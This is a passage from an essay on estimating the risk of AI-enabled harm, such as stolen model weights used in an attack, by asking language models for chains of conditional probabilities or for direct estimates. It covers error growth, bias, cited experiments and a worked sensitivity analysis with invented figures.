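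A suitable question for the second link of the running example would be: "Suppose the developer releases this model, whatever its safety tests show. Suppose also that someone steals the weights within a year, whether or not anybody notices. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the thief uses the model in a major attack within the following year?" The question repeats the release because the link is conditional on it. It has the answering model suppose the release and theft and estimate the probability of an attack, so the model doesn't have to rate an "if" sentence. "Whether or not anybody notices" keeps the model from assuming a theft that made the news. The question also needs a definition of "major attack", and the answer should allow decimals, since a probability of 0.2% would otherwise be rounded to 0.

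The phrase "whatever its safety tests show" is there so that the model doesn't treat the release as evidence that the tests went well. If the developer already has the results, the prompt should include them instead of that phrase, because the decision is now about a model with those results. If the analyst is an outsider who has just heard about the release, the prompt should open with "Suppose you learn that the developer has released this model", because the news is then evidence about the tests.

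It helps to put both openings to the AI system in separate conversations, and to ask about the damage itself as well as the links. If developers hold back models that fail their tests, a model released regardless of its results should carry more risk than one the analyst only hears has been released. If the two answers are the same, the system may be treating the tests as uninformative, or it may have ignored the difference in wording. The reasons it gives should help the analyst tell which.

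## Is a chain of estimates better than one direct estimate?

Asking for P(H|D) in one question is quicker than asking about each link, and the answer covers every route to the damage. Even with carefully worded links, splitting the question is worthwhile only if combining the links with an allowance for other routes tends to give a more accurate estimate.

### What splitting can gain

Safety engineers split a risk into parts because they can often count how many times the parts fail. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the 1975 reactor study, which used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward through the safety systems that then succeed or fail. Both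 methods assume that people can list the possible failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues doubt for AI systems that do open-ended work.

A chain of estimates can be much more accurate than a direct one when someone can observe each link. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for finding how often a model produces a rare, undesirable output. The method approaches the rare event in levels, discarding the cases below a threshold at each level and resampling the rest. The estimate is the product of the conditional probabilities of passing each level. Suppose there are three levels and a tenth of the cases pass each one, so the event has probability 0.001. With 1,000 cases per level, the estimate is typically off by about 16%, if resampled cases are as good as fresh ones. A direct count with the same total of 3,000 cases would find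 about three events and typically be off by 58%.

A chain of estimates from a language model could improve on one direct estimate in two ways, even though the model doesn't get its estimates by counting cases. Probabilities like 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 may be easier to judge than their product, 0.0015. Each link can also be updated separately with data. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) had models estimate the probability tables of 80 real Bayesian networks, and found that combining these estimates with data gave better probabilities than using data alone. One standard way to combine them is to treat a model's estimate of 0.3 for an attack given theft as equivalent to, say, ten imaginary thefts, three of which led to attacks. If the record then shows five comparable thefts, four of which led to attacks, the new estimate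 is 7/15, or 0.47. An analyst with only a direct estimate of P(H|D) has no simple way to use those five thefts.

### How errors grow along a chain

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If one estimate is twice its true value and another is half, the errors cancel, so the error in the product depends on whether the individual errors tend to go in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the typical size of a sum of n independent errors is √n times that of one error. If five estimates have independent errors and each is typically off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

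Between these extremes, let ρ be the correlation between any two of the errors. The √n then becomes √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Typical error, three links | Typical error, five links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.25 | 4.4 times | 9.0 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times | 15 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 32 times |

In the running example, doubling all three links raises the path probability from 0.0015 to 0.012, and halving them lowers it to 0.00019. (A link of 0.9 can't be twice as high, so large overestimates come mainly from small links.)

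Suppose the direct estimate is typically off by a factor of ten. A chain of five links is more accurate if each link is typically off by less than a factor of 2.8 and the errors are independent. If the errors all go in the same direction, each link must typically be off by less than a factor of about 1.6. Splitting a link further therefore helps only if the new links are much easier to judge than the old one.

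### Why one model's links lean together

The links in a chain usually come from one model, so one mistaken belief can distort several of them. If the model overrates thieves' skill, it will overestimate the chance of theft, of an attack and of huge damage. A general bias, such as a pull towards 50%, also shifts all the low probabilities in a chain the same way. In the cyber study, the simulated experts' low estimates of several quantities compounded in this way, so their total was far below the human one.

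The way the analyst asks the questions can add to the problem. Lorenz and Fritz note that keeping the conversation history between questions helps keep related estimates consistent, while resetting it keeps each answer independent of earlier ones. For a chain of risks, I would reset it. If the first answer is too high and the later ones build on it, the answers may look consistent only because they share the same error.

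Chains with known answers are the best test of whether estimates err in the same direction. An analyst could ask an AI system, for groups of past software flaws, how often someone published a working attack, how often criminals then used it, and how often a large company then suffered losses. The analyst would then divide each estimate by the observed frequency. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, the product of all three should be off by a factor of about 3.3 when the errors are independent and up to 8 when they go in the same direction.

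Without known answers, the analyst can compare several models. Suppose three models give these invented estimates:

| | Theft | Attack given theft | Damage given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Model B is highest on every link and C is lowest on every link, so B's product is 50 times C's. Shuffling the numbers within each column can reduce the gap to a factor of two (for instance, with products of 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002). If the models' errors were unrelated from link to link, the models would fall in the same order on all three links only one time in 36. This test can't detect a bias that all the models share, and they may well share one because they learn from much the same text.

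### Small probabilities

Suppose the true value of the last link in the running example is 0.002, and the model gives 0.01 because it rounds up to the smallest whole percentage above zero. The error is only 0.8 percentage points, but it raises the path probability from 0.00006 to 0.0003, five times the correct value. If the model instead rounds down to zero, the path probability is zero whatever the other links are.

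As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a forecaster avoids errors of this kind. Stating 0.01 for an event with probability 0.002 raises the expected Brier score by 0.008², or 0.000064. Stating 0.5 for an event with probability 0.508 raises it by the same amount, but the first error multiplies a product of estimates by five, while the second changes it by less than 2%. A logarithmic error measure reflects the factor of five. However, *Estimating Rare Events* notes that the logarithmic measures in earlier work are undefined when an estimate is zero.

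There is little direct evidence on how language models state probabilities below 1%, but there is some evidence that they favor round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, by having them state their confidence in answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the probability on the models' most likely numbers, 92% and 94% was on multiples of five. On a scale from 0 to 20, those shares fell to 67% and 70%. If the same pattern holds for forecasts, the multiples of five nearest to 0.2% are 0% and 5%, and 5% is 25 times too high.

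One reason to split an estimate into a chain is that the final probability may be tiny when the links are not. A scale of whole percentages can't express 0.0015, but it can express 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.0015. If one link is also tiny, the analyst can ask for a number of cases out of 100,000. That scale allows a small answer, though nobody seems to have shown that it makes the answer accurate.

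### Listing routes and listing steps

Splitting a question into parts can change the total estimate even when it adds no information. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Spelling out what A includes can increase its support, and therefore its judged probability. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

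An analyst who asks separately about damage from theft, from misuse through the developer's service and from anything else may therefore get a higher total than one who asks about damage in general. The analyst can't tell from the numbers alone whether the increase corrects for a route the general question made the model overlook or is an effect of the longer list.

Listing the steps to an outcome tends to make the estimate too low. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a 2015 analysis in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, which made the chance of passing all six roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky pointed to faults in the method. People don't adjust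 the later stages enough for what success at the earlier ones would show, they hesitate to give any stage a probability near 1, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

The earlier example of skilled and unskilled thieves illustrates the first fault. Each success makes it more likely that the thief is skilled, so the correct probabilities for the five links are 0.30, 0.43, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50. Someone who uses 0.30 for every link gets less than a sixth of the correct product.

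A chain of estimates can also give too high a figure, which Yudkowsky's objection doesn't rule out. In the simple account of language models' judgements described earlier, a true probability p gets an average estimate of (10p + 1)/12. For the running example, this would turn the three links into 0.167, 0.333 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0069, nearly five times the true path probability of 0.0015, but a direct estimate of the whole path would be much further off, at 0.085. The direct estimate is better for five links that are each truly 0.95. The true product is then 0.77, and the chain would give 0.51 and the direct estimate 0.73. The account is based on models from 2024 or earlier, but the calculation shows why splitting may help with rare events and do harm with near-certain ones.

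Research on people has found something similar. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity better by multiplying estimates of its parts. The method improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, but otherwise it often made estimates worse. They studied quantities rather than the probabilities of future events, so the result supports using chains for rare harms only indirectly.

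### Tests with language models

Telling a model to split the question within a single answer has not helped much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions, using four models from 2024. Compared with simply asking for a probability, a prompt to break the event into parts raised the Brier score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from simpler quantities) raised it by 0.008. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. A prompt to start from a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule raised the score by 0.030, a clear loss of accuracy.

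A second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, included a prompt closer to a chain of conditionals. The model had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event supposing each one was true, and then settle on a final answer. This raised the Brier score by 0.023, so the forecasts were again clearly less accurate. The model did not have to estimate how likely the related statements were, or the odds of the event if they were false. The law of total probability requires both, so the poor result is stronger evidence against this prompt than against splitting in general.

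Newer models did better when given research and forecasts on sub-questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. All of the gain came from better calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The experiment did not multiply the sub-forecasts together. Gemini also had extra research, which the system gathered two days later, so splitting the questions may explain little of the improvement.

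*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests a method in which a formula combines the parts. A language model lists factors that bear on a choice between two outcomes, then rates 128 random combinations of these factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program fits a probability for each factor and combines them. If two factors put an outcome at 0.8 and 0.7, the combined probability is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. For a new case, the language model identifies which factors the description settles, and the program averages over the rest.

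The test used 350 pairs of everyday conditions that favored the same outcome. The method had to estimate the outcome's probability under each condition separately, and the estimates had to match human judgements of which condition favored it more, or whether they tied. BIRD scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.33, while direct estimates from several models scored between 0.23 and 0.31. A version of BIRD that skipped the fitting and gave every factor 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which outcome it favored, scored 0.57. Most of the improvement therefore came from the list of factors and the formula, and little came from fitting precise numbers.

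The advantage shrank when a competing team repeated the comparison. Feng and colleagues had left out cases in which none of BIRD's factors matched the description. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept those cases and used a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, on a larger set of questions. BIRD scored 0.42, below the 0.47 for direct estimates, and reached 0.53 only when the researchers made it match every description to at least one factor. Their own method, which organizes many more factors into groups and allows for links between them, scored 0.61. When they kept the extra factors but removed the grouping, the score fell to 0.40. Adding factors can evidently make the answer worse if the formula counts overlapping factors as separate evidence.

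Neither study compared the probabilities with what later happened. BIRD also starts each outcome at 50%, so without relevant facts it would estimate a 50% chance of billion-dollar damage. On questions with known correct probabilities, *Latent Coherence* found that the estimate from a model's own decomposition was closer to the correct probability than its direct estimate in only 39 to 49% of cases.

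The links in a chain also may not reveal a model's reasoning. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree. They then compared pairs of finished forecasts, for 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, to find the actual disagreements. The predicted and actual disagreements overlapped less than random relabelling would produce. For a question about an airline's bankruptcy, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about the airline's cash, but they disagreed about how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered.

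On the Metaculus events, the model that named the questions hadn't seen the forecasters' web searches, which may explain part of the mismatch. But for the basketball games, it had read all the same reports as the forecasters. A factor can also be important without causing disagreement, if every forecast treats it the same way. Still, a list of links shows an analyst the chain's reasoning, and the direct answer may rest on something else. Reading several direct answers is a better way to find out what the direct answer rests on.

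### A worked procedure

In the running example, an analyst can use both methods and let each one check the other. All the answers below are invented.

The direct question should come first, so that the list of links in the chain can't influence the answer. The analyst asks how many of 100,000 such releases would lead to the damage, in separate conversations and preferably with several models. Asking for a number of cases out of 100 had the best average score of any single prompt in the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, though their main analysis couldn't distinguish the gain from chance. If the answers are 300, 600 and 1,200, the median is 600, which is a probability of 0.006.

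The analyst then asks for each link in a new conversation, and for the chance of damage if theft and attack do not both happen. With answers of 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.001, the total is 0.00247, as before.

The direct estimate is 2.4 times the chain's total. Averaging the two would hide the reason for the gap, so the analyst reads the explanations and finds that the direct answers mention criminals misusing the model through the developer's own service, which the off-path answer left out. When the analyst asks again and mentions this route, the model raises the off-path probability to 0.003, and the total becomes 0.0044. Part of the rise may come from mentioning the route, so the analyst keeps 0.001 as the lower limit for the off-path estimate.

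The next step is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one estimate at a time and holds the others fixed. The range tested for each estimate should come from the spread between models where possible, because a single model's stated ranges tend to be too narrow.

| Estimate | Range tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0037 to 0.0058 |
| Attack given theft | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0035 to 0.0054 |
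| Damage given both | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.0035 to 0.0059 |
| Damage off the path | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.0112 |

The analyst can also vary the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents and the benchmark from their simulated panels, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. If the estimated risk of theft stays the same after the analyst deletes the description of the developer's security, the model probably wasn't using that description.

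The range to report depends on whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If their errors are independent, a rough method is to add the squares of the four changes in each direction and take the square root, which gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.012. If the errors are all in the same direction, the range runs from the total with every estimate at its lower limit to the total with every estimate at its upper limit, or 0.0011 to 0.019. Unless a test has shown that the errors are close to independent, the analyst should report the wider range, giving the total as about 0.4% but possibly anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%.

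If the company's limit for this damage is 1%, the range doesn't show whether the release meets it. Varying any single link on the theft route within the ranges tried doesn't take the total above 1%, but varying the off-path estimate does. The analyst should therefore ask next about misuse through the developer's service and other routes, since a better estimate of theft would barely change the answer.
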